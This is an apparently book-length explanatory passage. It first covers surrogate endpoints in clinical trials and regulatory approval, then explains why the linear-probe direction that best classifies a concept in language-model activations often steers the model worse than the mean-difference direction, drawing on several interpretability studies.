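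Total HDL cholesterol may be the wrong quantity to measure. *Quo Vadis after AEGIS* reviews newer genetic studies in which cholesterol carried by medium-sized HDL particles was associated with a lower risk, and cholesterol in large ones with a higher risk. If those results hold up, two drugs could raise total HDL cholesterol by the same amount and have opposite effects on risk.

### LDL cholesterol and HIV viral load

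LDL cholesterol also began as a predictor, and lowering it does prevent heart attacks. In the Scandinavian Simvastatin Survival Study (1994), 4,444 patients with heart disease took either simvastatin or a placebo for a median of 5.4 years. Simvastatin lowered LDL by 35%, and 182 patients on simvastatin died, compared with 256 on placebo.

One good statin trial could not show that the benefit came from lower LDL rather than from something else statins do. Later trials made that alternative much less likely. In 2010 the Cholesterol Treatment Trialists' Collaboration pooled 26 statin trials with about 170,000 participants and found that each reduction of 1 mmol/L in LDL cut major vascular events by about a fifth. Ezetimibe, which blocks cholesterol absorption in the gut, then reduced events by about as much as expected from the statin trials, given its effect on LDL. Evolocumab, an antibody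 that helps the liver clear LDL from the blood, also reduced events. The three kinds of drug share little except their effect on LDL, so some other shared effect is unlikely to explain the benefit.

Genetic evidence also suggests that LDL contributes to coronary disease. In the study by Voight and colleagues, nine of ten variants that raise LDL were also associated with more heart attacks. *Lifelong Reduction of LDL-Cholesterol Related to a Common Variant* (Linsel-Nitschke, Götz and colleagues, 2008) linked a common variant of the LDL receptor gene to lower LDL and less coronary disease.

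Even so, LDL is not a safe surrogate for every drug. Torcetrapib lowered it by a quarter, and more patients died.

For HIV, the usual surrogate is viral load, the amount of the virus's RNA in the blood. Researchers had a strong biological reason to trust it, because the virus causes the disease and antiretroviral drugs work by stopping it from multiplying. In the late 1990s, scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and elsewhere also analysed antiretroviral trials with more than 5,000 patients, and found that patients whose viral load fell more on treatment were less likely to develop AIDS or die. The FDA then began to accept lasting suppression of the virus as grounds for full approval.

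An earlier HIV surrogate, the count of immune cells called CD4 cells, was less reliable. The virus destroys these cells, and people with fewer of them are closer to developing AIDS. In the Concorde trial (1994), 1,749 people with HIV but no symptoms started the drug zidovudine either at once or after symptoms appeared. Those who started at once had lastingly higher CD4 counts, but about 92% of them were alive after three years, compared with 94% of those who waited. Zidovudine raised the CD4 count, which does matter in HIV, without detectably improving survival.

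### Four ways for a surrogate to fail

Thomas Fleming and David DeMets used causal diagrams to sort such failures in a 1996 article, *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials: Are We Being Misled?* Each diagram has arrows linking the disease, the surrogate, the treatment and the true outcome.

- **The surrogate is not on the path from disease to outcome.** The disease produces both, so changing the surrogate leaves the outcome alone. The genetic evidence suggests that HDL cholesterol is largely a surrogate of this sort.
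- **The disease reaches the outcome by several paths, and the treatment affects only the one through the surrogate.** The surrogate improves a lot and the patient improves a little.
- **The treatment works by a path that bypasses the surrogate.** Here the surrogate leads researchers to reject a good treatment. In a trial of interferon gamma for chronic granulomatous disease, an inherited immune disorder, the drug had no measurable effect on the white blood cells' production of superoxide, which they use to kill bacteria. But it cut the risk of serious infection by about two-thirds.
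- **The treatment affects the outcome in a way that has nothing to do with the disease.** CAST and ILLUMINATE both seem to belong here, whatever else went wrong in them.

The surrogate can be an excellent predictor in all four cases.

### Prentice's criteria

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, proposed a strict definition. A measurement is a surrogate for a true outcome if testing whether the treatment affects the measurement is also a valid test of whether it affects the outcome. Write Z for the treatment, S for the surrogate and T for the true outcome. Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, set out four conditions for checking the definition in practice:

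1. Z affects S.
2. Z affects T.
3. S predicts T.
4. Once we know S, knowing Z tells us nothing more about T.

The fourth condition matters most. Suppose two patients have the same number of extra heartbeats, but only one takes flecainide. If the drug makes a new heart attack deadlier, their chances of dying differ, and the condition fails. Prentice says a surrogate must "capture" any relationship between the treatment and the outcome, so the treatment can't affect the outcome by a path that bypasses the surrogate.

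A measurement can therefore be a surrogate for one set of treatments but not for another. In one of Prentice's examples, smoking histories might be used to compare educational programmes to prevent lung cancer, because the programmes work by getting people to smoke less. The same histories would be useless for comparing pills meant to prevent lung cancer in smokers.

Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about how many surrogates would qualify, and pointed to the Multiple Risk Factor Intervention Trial. That trial lowered its participants' blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking relative to a control group, but did not produce the expected reduction in deaths from heart disease. One reason may be that damage from earlier years persists. Someone who has just given up smoking has a higher risk than a person with the same current habits who never smoked.

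The fourth condition is also hard to verify. A statistical test can fail to find an effect of treatment beyond S, but with too few patients it would fail anyway. Freedman and co-workers suggested estimating how much of the treatment's effect S accounts for:

proportion explained = 1 − (effect of Z on T after adjusting for S) / (effect of Z on T)

Buyse and colleagues calculated this for two trials of chemotherapy for ovarian cancer. The surrogate was the time until the disease progressed, and the outcome was survival. The effect of treatment on survival, on a logarithmic scale, was 0.149 before adjustment and −0.051 after it, so the "proportion" was 134%.

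A deeper problem with adjusting for S is that S is measured after treatment has begun, while randomisation makes the treated and untreated groups alike only at the start of a trial. A patient who reaches a low S only with the drug's help may be sicker than one who reaches it without the drug. Comparing them brings back the hidden common causes that randomisation was supposed to remove.

### Association across patients and across trials

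Buyse and colleagues therefore separated the association between S and T across patients from the association across trials. A doctor giving a prognosis needs to know whether, among patients given the same treatment, those with a better S tend to have a better T. A regulator who has only seen a drug's effect on S needs to know whether treatments that improve S more also improve T more.

In the ovarian cancer trials, the correlation between time to progression and survival across patients was 0.94. Some of this correlation was guaranteed, because the investigators counted death as progression, so a patient who died before the cancer progressed had the same value for both. Adding a third drug to the chemotherapy lengthened the time to progression by about 26% and survival by about 16%. On the logarithmic scale these effects are 0.228 and 0.149, so the effect on survival was 0.65 times the effect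 on progression. If that ratio held for other treatments, one that increased log time to progression by 0.4 would increase log survival by 0.26. But Buyse and colleagues warn that this prediction rests on a strong assumption, since it amounts to drawing a line through the origin and a single point.

A better estimate needs many trials. For each trial i, the analyst estimates αᵢ, the treatment's effect on S, and βᵢ, its effect on T, and then fits a line to the pairs:

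βᵢ = c + m·αᵢ + error

The R² of this line is the share of the variation in the true effects that the surrogate effects account for. Burzykowski counts a surrogate as valid at the trial level when R² is close to 1. Four ovarian cancer trials were too few for this analysis, so Buyse and colleagues treated each hospital in the two larger trials as a separate trial. Together with the two smaller trials, this gave them 50 units.

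Drugs that block CETP show how a surrogate with a strong association across patients can do badly across trials. In 2016 *CANHEART* could say that all the drugs for raising HDL had failed to improve outcomes in large trials. The following year a trial of anacetrapib, another CETP inhibitor, found a small benefit. These are the main results for four drugs of this type:

| Drug | Patients | Change in HDL | Change in risk of major cardiovascular events |
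|---|---|---|---|
| Torcetrapib | 15,067 | +72% | +25% |
| Dalcetrapib | 15,871 | +31% to +40% | +4% (not significant) |
| Evacetrapib | 12,092 | +133% | +1% (not significant) |
| Anacetrapib | 30,449 | +104% | −9% |

The drug that raised HDL most did not benefit patients. Anacetrapib, which also raised HDL, did benefit them, but it lowered the cholesterol in LDL and similar particles too, and that alone is enough to explain the benefit.

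A good fit across trials is still a correlation, because each trial randomises its patients but nobody assigns drugs to trials at random. The drugs in past trials may share a mechanism that a new drug lacks. A surrogate that has worked for ten statins therefore deserves considerable trust for an eleventh, but less for a new type of drug.

### The surrogate paradox

The failures so far involve a surrogate that isn't a cause of the outcome, or a treatment that also acts by another path. A surrogate can mislead even without either problem. Suppose S really does affect Y, a health score where higher is better, and the treatment affects Y only through S. There are two kinds of patient:

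| | Share of patients | Treatment's effect on S | Effect of one unit of S on Y | Treatment's effect on Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 80% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Type B | 20% | −1 | +10 | −10 |
| Average | | +0.6 | +2 | −2 |

The treatment raises S by 1 in the 80% of patients for whom S has no effect on Y, and lowers S by 1 in the 20% for whom each extra unit of S raises Y by 10. It therefore lowers Y by 2 on average. One randomised trial finds that the treatment raises S by 0.6 on average (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1). Another experiment sets S directly and finds that each extra unit raises Y by 2 on average (0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 10). Multiplying these two averages gives the wrong prediction that the treatment will raise Y by 1.2.

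Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. Let a be the treatment's effect on S in a given patient and b the effect of S on Y in the same patient. The treatment's average effect on Y is the average of the product ab, which is not generally the product of the averages:

average of ab = (average of a) × (average of b) + covariance of a and b

Here that is −2 = 0.6 × 2 − 3.2. The covariance is negative because a is low in the patients whose b is high. A trial of any size that measures only S cannot reveal the covariance.

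The reversal can't happen if the treatment affects Y only through S, the treatment doesn't lower S in anyone, and raising S doesn't harm anyone. We can't tell from an average effect on S whether these conditions hold, but we sometimes can from biology. For example, an effective antiretroviral probably wouldn't increase the virus in a fifth of patients, and having more HIV probably wouldn't benefit them.

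### How regulators use surrogates

Regulators still rely heavily on surrogates. The FDA publishes a table of those it has accepted or might accept. A drug can get traditional approval if it improves a validated surrogate, such as blood pressure or HIV viral load. For serious diseases with few good treatments, the FDA can grant accelerated approval if the surrogate is only "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. The manufacturer must then normally run a trial to confirm the benefit. Under a law passed in December 2022, the FDA can require this trial to be under way before it approves the drug, and in January 2025 the agency published draft guidance on what counts as under way.

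Decisions about surrogates depend partly on whether the association with later outcomes holds across trials as well as across patients. In April 2024 a panel of FDA advisers considered a surrogate for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Patients met it if a very sensitive test found no cancer cells in their bone marrow. Pooled analyses had found a strong association with later outcomes across patients but a weaker one across trials. The panel voted 12–0 that the evidence was good enough for accelerated approval, under which regulators can still correct a mistake after a later trial.

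Later trials often fail to show a benefit. In 2024 Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff examined 46 uses of cancer drugs that had received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for 20 of them (43%). The FDA had nevertheless converted 29 (63%) to regular approval.

Wallach and colleagues, also in 2024, studied 37 surrogates for non-cancer chronic diseases from the FDA's table. They searched for meta-analyses of whether treatment effects on each surrogate predicted effects on patients' health, and found none for 22 of the 37 (59%). Those 22 may still be valid, but nobody has pooled the trials to check them as the Cholesterol Treatment Trialists did for LDL.

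Regulators can also disagree about the same drug. Elevidys is a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, in which boys lack the muscle protein dystrophin. The FDA granted it accelerated approval in 2023 because it made patients' muscles produce a shortened version of the protein. A randomised trial of 125 boys then failed to show a significant improvement on its main measure of movement. The FDA still widened the approval in 2024, citing other measurements from the trial, but the European Medicines Agency's drug committee recommended against approval in July 2025.

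In August 2025 the FDA issued draft guidance recommending that randomised cancer trials assess whether a drug shortens patients' lives, even when survival is not the main endpoint.

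## Why is the direction that classifies best often not the one that steers best?

The direction that classifies best can steer poorly for a purely statistical reason. A probe is trained to separate two classes, and the best way to do that is often to use some entries of the activation only to cancel noise in others. Steering with the probe's weights changes those noise-cancelling entries too, which may have no effect on the behaviour or may push it the wrong way.

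### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists ran into this problem with classifiers that infer from brain recordings what a person is doing or perceiving. A classifier can give a large weight to a sensor even if the brain activity recorded there is unrelated to the task, though many took such weights as a sign that it was related. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) give a simple example in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. One sensor records the signal of interest s plus a strong disturbance d, such as the heartbeat, so x₁ = s + d. A second sensor records only the disturbance, so x₂ = d. The best classifier subtracts the second from the first, because x₁ − x₂ = s. Its weights are (1, −1), so the second sensor gets as much weight as the first although it records none of the signal.

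In another of their examples, the best classifier gives the uninformative sensor twice the weight of the informative one. The classifier's output has a correlation of 0.92 with the true class, compared with 0.83 for the informative sensor alone and 0.04 for the uninformative one.

Haufe and colleagues therefore distinguish a filter from a pattern. A filter is the set of weights that extracts a signal from the data. A pattern shows how strongly, and with which sign, the signal appears in each entry of the data. In the heartbeat example, the filter is (1, −1) and the pattern is (1, 0). Engineers building a brain-computer interface for a paralysed patient need a good filter, because they only want to read the patient's intention. A surgeon deciding where to cut needs the pattern, because the filter could lead them to remove the wrong tissue, and the position of someone who wants to steer a language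 model is more like the surgeon's.

For a probe, the filter is the weight vector w. The pattern is the mean difference, which we can write as Δμ. Let Σ be the within-class covariance matrix, a table of how much each entry varies among examples of the same class and how much each pair of entries varies together. If both classes follow bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions with the same Σ, the most accurate possible probe has the weights

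w = Σ⁻¹Δμ

This is Fisher's linear discriminant, which dates from 1936. Multiplying both sides by Σ turns the filter back into the pattern:

Σw = Δμ

Haufe and colleagues proved a more general version for any linear classifier. The classifier's pattern is proportional to the covariance between each entry of the data and the classifier's score, so researchers can compute it from the recorded data and the weights.

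The filter and the pattern point the same way only if multiplying Δμ by Σ doesn't change its direction. That happens, for example, when the noise is equally strong in every direction.

### An example with two entries

Suppose an activation has two entries, and the average for runs with some behaviour exceeds the average for runs without it by Δμ = (2, 0). Within each class, the same random disturbance, with variance 1, affects both entries, and each entry also has independent noise of its own with variance 0.1. The rows of Σ are then (1.1, 1) and (1, 1.1), and the best probe is

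w = Σ⁻¹Δμ = (2/0.21) × (1.1, −1)

Scaled to length 1, this direction is (0.74, −0.67), 42 degrees away from Δμ. The probe subtracts most of the second entry from the first because this removes most of the shared disturbance. Multiplying (1.1, −1) by Σ gives (0.21, 0), which points along Δμ again.

For Gaussian classes, the AUROC of a direction is Φ(d′/√2), where d′ is the gap between the two class averages divided by the standard deviation within a class, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Along Δμ, the gap is 2 and the standard deviation is 1.05, so d′ is 1.91 and the AUROC is 0.91. Along the probe's direction, the gap is only 1.48, but the standard deviation falls to 0.32, so d′ is 4.58 and the AUROC is 0.999.

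Suppose the later layers produce the behaviour in proportion to the sum of the two entries. A push of length 1 along Δμ raises the sum by 1, but a push of the same length along the probe's direction raises it by only 0.74 − 0.67 = 0.07, because it raises one entry and lowers the other by almost as much.

Pushing by 1.48 along the probe's direction would raise the average probe score of the class without the behaviour to that of the other class. But it would raise the sum by only 0.10, or 5% of the gap of 2 between the classes.

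The outcome depends on what the later layers respond to:

| Later layers respond to | Push of 1 along Δμ | Push of 1 along the probe |
|---|---|---|
| First entry | +1 | +0.74 |
| First entry plus second | +1 | +0.07 |
| First entry plus twice the second | +1 | −0.61 |
| First entry minus second | +1 | +1.41 |

In the third row the probe's direction steers the wrong way, and in the last row it steers better than the mean difference. So we can infer from the statistics that the two directions generally differ, but to work out which one steers better, we also need to know how sensitive the later layers are to each.

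### Early comparisons in language models

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) compared several directions for making LLaMA-7B, an early open model, answer more truthfully. They used TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. They trained a probe on the output of each attention head, one of several units that work in parallel within an attention block, to distinguish true answers from false ones. The best probe was right 83.3% of the time.

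They then steered the heads whose probes were most accurate, and multiplied a score for truthfulness by a score for informativeness, since a model that always replies "I have no comment" never says anything false. They searched for the best strength for each direction separately. The table also gives the side effect, measured as the Kullback–Leibler divergence on ordinary web text:

| Direction | Truthful × informative | Side effect |
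|---|---|---|
| No steering | 30.5% | 0 |
| Random | 31.2% | 0.02 |
| Contrast-consistent search | 33.4% | 0.06 |
| Probe weights | 34.8% | 0.06 |
| Mean difference | 42.3% | 0.27 |

(Contrast-consistent search finds a direction from pairs of true and false answers without using labels for which is which.)

Steering along the mean difference improved the score by 11.8 percentage points, compared with 4.3 for steering along the probe's weights. But the mean difference also had more than four times the side effect, so we can't tell from the table which direction steers better for a given amount of disruption. Li and colleagues did observe that the model tolerated stronger pushes along the mean difference.

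*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) explains why logistic regression, the usual way to train a probe, can miss the direction that represents truth. If the model represents truth and an unrelated feature along directions that are not at right angles, variation in the unrelated feature also changes the score along the truth direction. Logistic regression reduces this interference by tilting the probe away from the truth direction. In the two-entry example, the shared disturbance is the unrelated feature, with direction (1, 1).

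Marks and Tegmark recommended using the mean difference, Δμ, as the candidate truth direction, and correcting it with the inverse covariance, Σ⁻¹, only for classification. They proved that logistic regression finds Σ⁻¹Δμ when data is unlimited and the classes have equal covariances.

To test the directions, they gave two LLaMA-2 models a prompt with two statements about Spanish words, each labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by a third statement for the model to label. They added a direction to the activations when the third statement was false, and subtracted it when the statement was true. An effect of 0 means that steering changed nothing. An effect of 1 means that the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it did genuinely true ones, or the reverse. None of the training data concerned Spanish words. Each cell gives the effect of the logistic probe's direction first and the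 mean difference second:

| Training statements | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and their countries | 0.13 / 0.77 | 0.19 / 0.90 | 0.55 / 0.58 | 0.99 / 0.89 |
| The same, plus negations | 0.33 / 0.85 | 0.52 / 0.97 | 0.61 / 0.81 | 1.00 / 0.95 |
| "x is larger than y" | 0.28 / 0.71 | 0.27 / 0.79 | 0.61 / 0.67 | 0.96 / 1.01 |
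| The same, plus "smaller than" | 0.07 / 0.26 | 0.13 / 0.53 | 0.54 / 0.66 | 1.02 / 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05 / 0.70 | 0.08 / 0.54 | 0.18 / 0.68 | 0.46 / 0.27 |

In the 13-billion-parameter model, the mean difference steered far better in every row, although the two kinds of probe classified the Spanish statements about equally well. Most of this advantage disappeared in the 70-billion-parameter model. There, the two were about equally good at turning true into false in the four rows where the probes were trained on true and false statements.

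The comparison somewhat favoured the mean difference. Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that, by its own probe's score, it would turn the average false statement into the average true one. For the logistic probe, the resulting push is only the part of Δμ that lies along the probe, so it is always shorter. In the two-entry example, its length is 1.48, compared with 2 for the mean difference. That difference in length is much too small to explain the gap between 0.13 and 0.77, unless the logistic probe lies at a very wide angle to the mean difference.

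Adding "smaller than" statements to the training data made the probes more accurate on the Spanish statements. But in the smaller model, it reduced the effect of steering with the mean difference from 0.71 to 0.26 one way and from 0.79 to 0.53 the other way. Marks and Tegmark found this surprising and did not explain it.

The last row of the table seems to show the opposite case, a direction that steers truth judgements but cannot classify truth. Its training data contained no factual claims, only text ending in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. Probes trained on this text did worse than chance on some sets of true and false statements, because negated statements are often true but improbable. The larger model also assigns high probability to some false ones, such as "The city of Paris is not in France". Yet the mean difference from this text changed the models'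 truth judgements by up to 0.70.

This is partly because truth and probability were strongly correlated (0.95) for the Spanish statements, and the "likely text" probe also classified truth accurately on them. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it appears that a direction can control truth judgements without predicting truth.

### Directions between the probe and the mean difference

These experiments compared a few fixed directions without equalising their side effects. Sadeghi and Becker held the side effect constant and tested a range of directions from the probe to the mean difference.

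Activations have thousands of entries, and researchers rarely have enough labelled examples to estimate a Σ that they can invert. A standard remedy is to add a constant λ to each of its diagonal entries, which gives the directions

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

where I is the identity matrix. When λ is small, the direction cancels as much noise as the estimate of Σ allows. When λ is very large, Σ hardly matters and the direction approaches Δμ. Sadeghi and Becker measure λ in units of τ, the average within-class variance per entry. In the two-entry example τ is 1.1, and the range looks like this if the later layers respond to the sum:

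| λ | Angle from Δμ | AUROC | Change in the sum from a push of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42° | 0.999 | 0.07 |
| τ | 24° | 0.986 | 0.50 |
| 10τ | 5° | 0.927 | 0.91 |
| Infinite (Δμ) | 0° | 0.911 | 1.00 |

The experiment used three open models, LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, and was run with 13 values of λ and also with Δμ itself. The truthfulness test used TruthfulQA and measured how much steering increased the log-likelihood of the true answer relative to the best false one. The sentiment test used 2,000 restaurant and business reviews from Yelp. Its steering prompt was the start of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was", and it measured how steering changed the odds of eight positive words, such as "great", against eight negative ones.

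They steered with each direction at six strengths, then interpolated to estimate its effect when every direction disturbed neutral text by the same small amount. This kept a direction from seeming to steer better merely because it disturbed neutral text more.

In all six combinations of model and concept, the direction that classified best was not the one that steered best. Classification was best near λ = τ, where AUROC on new examples was 0.96 to 0.98. At the mean difference, AUROC fell to between 0.60 and 0.89. Steering was strongest at λ between 10τ and 316τ, much closer to the mean difference.

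For truthfulness, the direction at τ had only 21% to 64% of the mean difference's effect, and no intermediate direction was clearly better than the mean difference. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference (99% to 111% of its effect). An intermediate direction, chosen on one set of reviews and tested on another, steered 27% to 56% better.

A simple calculation explains most of this. If only the part of a push along Δμ matters, a direction's effect relative to Δμ is the cosine of the angle between them, multiplied by how much harder one can push along that direction for the same side effect. For the probe direction, the cosine was 0.25 to 0.46 (an angle of 63 to 76 degrees). The fixed side effect allowed a push only 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard, which was not enough to compensate. The calculation correctly predicted the region of strongest steering in all six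 cases. It underestimated the effect of the intermediate directions for sentiment in LLaMA and Qwen, so the component at right angles to Δμ must also have helped there.

Gemma's mean difference was almost useless as a classifier, with an AUROC of 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment. If the classes are Gaussian, an AUROC of 0.60 means their averages are about a third of a standard deviation apart along that direction. Yet the same direction steered Gemma well. Most of its length seems to lie along components that vary widely for unrelated reasons and have little effect on the output. These components would make it a poor classifier but still let it steer the model.

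### How robust is the difference?

In the main experiment, the probe and the steering intervention worked on different text. For sentiment, the probe used the first 120 words of a review, while the steering prompt contained only the first 24 and the closing phrase. Perhaps the best directions differed only because the texts did. Sadeghi and Becker therefore repeated the experiment with matching texts. The table gives steering effects as multiples of the mean difference's effect:

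| | λ = τ, original texts | λ = τ, matched texts | Best chosen direction, original | Best chosen direction, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, LLaMA | 0.21 | 0.29 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.25 | 0.19 | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.64 | 1.30 | 1.07 | 1.87 |
| Sentiment, LLaMA | 0.76 | 0.22 | 1.31 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.79 | 0.34 | 1.56 | 1.31 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.27 | 0.99 |

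In all six cases, the best steering direction was still closer to the mean difference than the best probe was. But intermediate directions lost most of their advantage for sentiment, so that advantage came largely from the mismatch between the texts.

Gemma's truthfulness result was the opposite. With matched texts, the direction at τ steered 30% better than the mean difference, mainly because the mean difference had only a third of the effect it had before. The best direction was still closer to the mean difference than the direction at τ was, but an engineer choosing between only the probe and the mean difference would have done better with the probe.

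Sadeghi and Becker also repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model. Directions closer to the mean difference steered better in 59 of 60 combinations of depth, model and concept. The exception was truthfulness at an early layer of LLaMA, where the mean difference didn't steer at all. The same pattern appeared when they rotated activations towards a direction instead of adding it, in the four cases where rotation could reach the chosen level of side effect.

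The comparison across depths also showed that a probe can classify well at a layer where steering has almost no effect. At layer 28 of LLaMA's 32 layers, the best truthfulness probe had an AUROC of 0.94. But steering with the mean difference had an effect of only 0.01 there, compared with 0.46 at layer 10, even though the allowed side effect was larger at layer 28.

These results are for directions calculated from the formula, and probes trained by logistic regression may differ. With fewer examples than entries, logistic regression tends towards the direction that leaves the widest margin between the classes, which does not exactly match w(λ) for any λ. The steering effects here are measured as changes in log-likelihoods, so a direction can have a sizeable effect without changing the model's answer.

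### Moving directions between models

A filter and a pattern also transfer differently between models. Suppose a linear map M converts model A's activations into approximations of model B's. A steering vector v in A is a displacement, so it becomes Mv in B. To use A's probe w on B, we have to convert B's activation h back into A's space with a reverse map N and then take the inner product with w. Since w·(Nh) = (Nᵀw)·h, the probe to use in B is Nᵀw, where Nᵀ is the transpose of N.

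Sadeghi and Becker fitted such maps on 12,800 pieces of neutral text for each ordered pair of their models. Transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the target model's own above-chance AUROC. Transferred mean differences kept 44% to 93% of the target's own steering effect. In 11 of 12 comparisons, the mean difference kept a smaller share than the probe did.

There is only thin evidence that models are more alike in how a concept can be detected than in how it can be changed. A probe with an AUROC close to 1 can lose a lot of separation while losing little AUROC. Measured by d′, the probes kept only 65% to 79% of their separation, and did better than steering in 9 of the 12 comparisons. The maps also fitted the truthfulness and sentiment texts much less well than neutral text, which may have hurt the steering vectors. All 12 comparisons come from the same three models, and nine of them were inconclusive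 by the criteria that Sadeghi and Becker set in advance.

The check on the two transfer rules is more convincing. When Gemma's mean difference was moved into LLaMA and Qwen with the rule for steering vectors, it had 62% to 81% of the effect of those models' own mean differences. When it was moved with the rule for probes instead, it had almost no effect (between −13% and 7%).

### Steering models towards "I don't know"

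For a third concept, Sadeghi and Becker tried to get models to admit ignorance. They asked 4,000 factual questions from PopQA, whose subjects range from famous to obscure, and allowed "I don't know" as an answer. Each model gave one main answer and five randomly sampled answers. The "unknown" direction was the mean difference between questions where none of the six answers was correct and questions where at least one was.

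They called a wrong answer uncertain if at most two of the five samples repeated it and no answer was correct, and confident if at least four repeated it. Steering towards "unknown" increased the share of "I don't know" answers by these amounts, in percentage points:

| | LLaMA | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain errors | 44 | 30 | 18 |
| Confident errors | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Correct answers | 7 | 3 | 1 |
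| Uncertain errors, random direction | 7 | 9 | 1 |

The mean difference helped mostly when the model was already uncertain. It rarely turned wrong answers into correct ones, and a random direction did so about as often.

For this concept, the probe's direction steered nearly as well as the mean difference. It increased abstention on uncertain errors by 32 points in LLaMA, 28 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma. The labels may partly explain this. The models had declined to answer most of the questions in the "unknown" class, so both directions largely separated questions the model would refuse to answer from those it would answer correctly.

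A probe can also help by selecting when to steer. Sadeghi and Becker tried steering only on questions that the probe flagged as unlikely to get a correct answer. For the same number of correct answers lost, this produced more abstention on uncertain errors than steering on every question (29 points against 25 in LLaMA, 25 against 12 in Qwen and 17 against 15 in Gemma). But the method met the criteria they had set in advance only in Qwen, and in LLaMA a simpler signal, the spread of the model's probabilities for the first word of its answer, selected questions better than the probe.

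### Can a different inner product unify reading and steering?

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, gave the proof mentioned earlier, which connects measuring a concept with modifying it at the last layer. There the activation h determines the probability of each token y through an output vector g(y):

P(y) ∝ exp(h · g(y))

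For example, "queen" and "king" differ by the concept "female rather than male". The log-odds of "queen" against "king" are h · (g(queen) − g(king)). If g(queen) − g(king), g(woman) − g(man), and the differences for all similar pairs point along one direction, that direction is the concept's reading direction, and its inner product with h measures the concept.

A good steering vector for gender has to raise the odds of "queen" over "king" without, for example, making the text more French. It therefore needs a positive inner product with the reading direction for gender and a zero inner product with the reading direction for language. Suppose those reading directions are (1, 0) and (1, 1), and each score is the activation's inner product with one of them. Adding (1, 0) to the activation raises both scores by 1, which makes the next word more likely to be female and more likely to be French.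 Adding (1, −1) raises the gender score by 1 and doesn't change the language score, so the best steering vector is 45 degrees away from the reading direction for gender.

Park and colleagues also point out that training doesn't determine these angles. If we stretch all the activations along one axis and shrink the output vectors to match, every probability stays the same, but the angles between directions change. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) therefore treats the hypothesis as a family of claims, each with its own rule for which representations are equivalent. Ordinary geometry often works reasonably well anyway. One possible reason, according to *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, is that gradient descent, the usual training procedure, tends to put independent concepts almost at right angles.

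Park and colleagues choose an inner product in which any two concepts that can vary independently are at right angles. They call this a causal inner product and write it as u·(Mv) for a matrix M. They proved that, given enough such concepts, multiplying a concept's reading direction by M gives its steering vector, so the two directions are equivalent under this inner product. In the example, the rows of M are (1, −1) and (−1, 2). M turns the reading direction for gender, (1, 0), into the steering vector (1, −1). It turns the reading direction for language, (1, 1), into (0, 1), which changes language without changing gender.

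To estimate M in a real model, they assume that knowing one concept's value for a word picked at random from the vocabulary tells us little about another concept's value. They then use the inverse covariance matrix of the output vectors as the estimate. The theory leaves one number per dimension undetermined, and they set these to 1 without a principled reason.

Sadeghi and Becker's results agree with the idea that one must convert a reading direction before steering with it. Haufe and colleagues' rule for turning a filter into a pattern has the same form, with the covariance of the activations as the matrix. In the main experiment, that conversion gave nearly the best steering direction for truthfulness. It did not for sentiment, at least with the original texts. For truthfulness in Gemma, the best direction depended on whether the prompt included an instruction, which a fixed matrix for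 each layer would not predict.

These experiments do not test the theorem, because Sadeghi and Becker did not calculate a causal inner product. The theorem also concerns an idealised reading direction, which a trained probe may not match. For example, Park and colleagues note that a probe for gender may partly detect French if French text in the training data is disproportionately about men.

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that the estimated inner product makes almost everything perpendicular. Under it, words for joy were nearly perpendicular to sadness, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. Categories filled with random words were also nearly perpendicular, as were concepts in a model whose output vectors were random. Perpendicularity under this inner product is therefore poor evidence that the model represents two concepts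 as independent.

The definition also needs pairs of single words that differ only in the concept, and it's hard to see which pairs would define truthfulness or sycophancy. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Nguyen and Leng, 2025) drops this requirement by using differences between activations. Its method scales the differences to a common length and adds them up, which makes it close to a mean difference again.

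### The mean difference is also only a correlation

The mean difference, Δμ, should steer in the right direction if the strength of a behaviour is r·h for some vector r and the labels record the behaviour itself. The average strength in the two classes then differs by r·Δμ, which must be positive, so pushing along Δμ strengthens the behaviour. These assumptions don't guarantee the same for Σ⁻¹Δμ, as the third row of the earlier table showed.

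But the argument assumes that the behaviour depends only on this activation. In a transformer, the output can also depend on activations at other positions in the text, and those usually differ between the classes too. The difference in behaviour is then r·Δμ plus the contribution of everything else. If everything else accounts for the whole difference or more, r·Δμ is zero or negative.

The mean difference also includes anything that happens to vary with the label. If the true statements in a dataset are mostly short and the false ones long, Δμ will partly encode length. Turning a filter into a pattern doesn't remove this problem, because the pattern is calculated from the same recorded data.

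In the coin machine, S averages 0.82 when the behaviour occurs and 0.18 when it does not, a mean difference of 0.64. With only one variable, no other direction could classify better by cancelling noise. If we raise S by 0.64, or any other amount, the behaviour still occurs 50% of the time.

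## How can a model contain information that its behaviour does not depend on?

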